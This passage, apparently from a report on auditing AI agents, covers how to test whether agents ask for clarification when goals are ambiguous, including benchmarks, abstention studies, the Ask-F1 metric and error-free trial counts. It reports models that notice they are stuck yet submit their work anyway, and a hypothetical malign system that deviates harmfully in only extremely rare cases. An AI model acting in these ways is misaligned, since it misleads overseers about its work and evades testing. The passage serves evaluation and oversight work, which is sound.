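Auditors could plant ambiguities by training an agent on 50 versions of a game, each with a different pair of features that always occur together, and then separating each pair. If the agent asks in all 50 cases, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6% of ambiguities of this kind. They also need unambiguous cases to catch agents that ask too often. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a test of 8,220 prompts, 44.7% of which have no answer, so a model that always abstained would be wrong on more than half.

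The planted gaps need checking too. For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information. The first condition rules out gaps that an agent can fill by guessing, and the second rules out tasks that are simply too hard.

Language models have done badly on tests of this kind. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training models to reason made them 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models abstain less well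 than versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions. The reasoning models reasoned for at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that models trained specifically to abstain do better, while size and general reasoning ability don't reliably help.

Models are especially bad at recognizing that a request has more than one meaning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on instructions for a robot, each paired with a picture of the robot's surroundings. The models abstained in 41.3% of cases when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, but in only 2.6% when it could refer to several objects. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues tested agents that asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing and 13.2% when it was ambiguous. Two goals that both fit the training data are more like an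 ambiguous instruction than a missing one, so a test that only leaves out information would probably overstate how well an agent handles goal ambiguity.

Some models notice a problem and carry on anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted its work in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures. Auditors should therefore count how often an agent notices an ambiguity separately from how often it asks about it, because failing to notice and failing to ask need different remedies.

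**Risk and coverage.** For each new input, auditors record the share of hypotheses that support the agent's answer. They then gradually raise the share required for the agent to act, plotting coverage and selective risk at each step. Risk falls with coverage if disagreement is a good sign of error, but stays the same on average if the agent abstains at random. The file assistant would do no better than random abstention, because its three rules agree as much on the files the lawyers need as on the rest. Each kind of change in the data needs its own curve, since an average could hide the one on which the agent fails.

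Good results on complete instructions are a poor guide to how a model handles incomplete or unclear ones. Of the five models Huang and colleagues tested, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full information and the lowest when something was missing or ambiguous.

**Removing the intended goal.** In CoinRun, an agent without "get the coin" on its list of candidate goals gives no warning at the ledge. Auditors can test for this failure by treating each of, say, 20 candidate goals in turn as the intended one, removing it from the list, and counting the cases in which the agent asks or raises an alarm before its first wrong action. If it does so in only 6 of the 20 cases, its silence is weak evidence that it is acting correctly. Deleting a goal from a list isn't enough for a neural network, which may still be able to express that goal. Auditors can instead hide the relevant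 feature from the network's input, for example by making the coin invisible. Even a good result covers only goals that somebody thought of, so the random checks have to continue after deployment.

**Questions asked and needed.** When auditors have planted the gaps, they know how many questions an agent needs. HiL-Bench has 3.8 gaps per task on average. Trinh and colleagues combine precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about:

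Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80%, but if only 8% of its questions are relevant, its score is 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the comparison, 57.5% on database tasks. The score weights all gaps equally, so auditors should list separately any missed gap that could have caused serious harm.

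**Error-free trials.** The formula for how many training runs an ensemble needs to reveal a rare goal also applies to errors in testing. To support a claim that an agent's error rate is below p with 95% confidence, auditors need n independent trials without an error, where

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For an error rate of 1%, the exact number is 299, or roughly 300. If the agent makes one error, the same claim requires 473 trials. Only trials in which the agent acted count, so an agent with 60% coverage needs about 500 inputs to produce 300 trials that count.

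The trials also have to resemble the situations the claim is about. A random sample of 300 files from the shared drive would include only about nine that the lawyers need. Even if an assistant handled all nine correctly, its error rate on such files could still be as high as 28%. To support a claim about the files the lawyers need, all 300 trials must use files of that kind.

Running the same test several times shows how consistent an agent is, but it doesn't replace testing in new situations. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, agents using the smaller DeepSeek V4 model correctly completed 39.9% of the tasks with missing or ambiguous information at least once in three attempts, but only 11.0% all three times.

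Testing can't rule out very rare disasters. In the AXRP interview, Christiano imagined a system that works well except in one of every quadrillion decisions, when it starts killing people. A malign hypothesis could also deviate only in cases that rare. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a quadrillion, testers would need about 3 × 10^15 error-free trials, which would take about 95,000 years at 1,000 trials per second.
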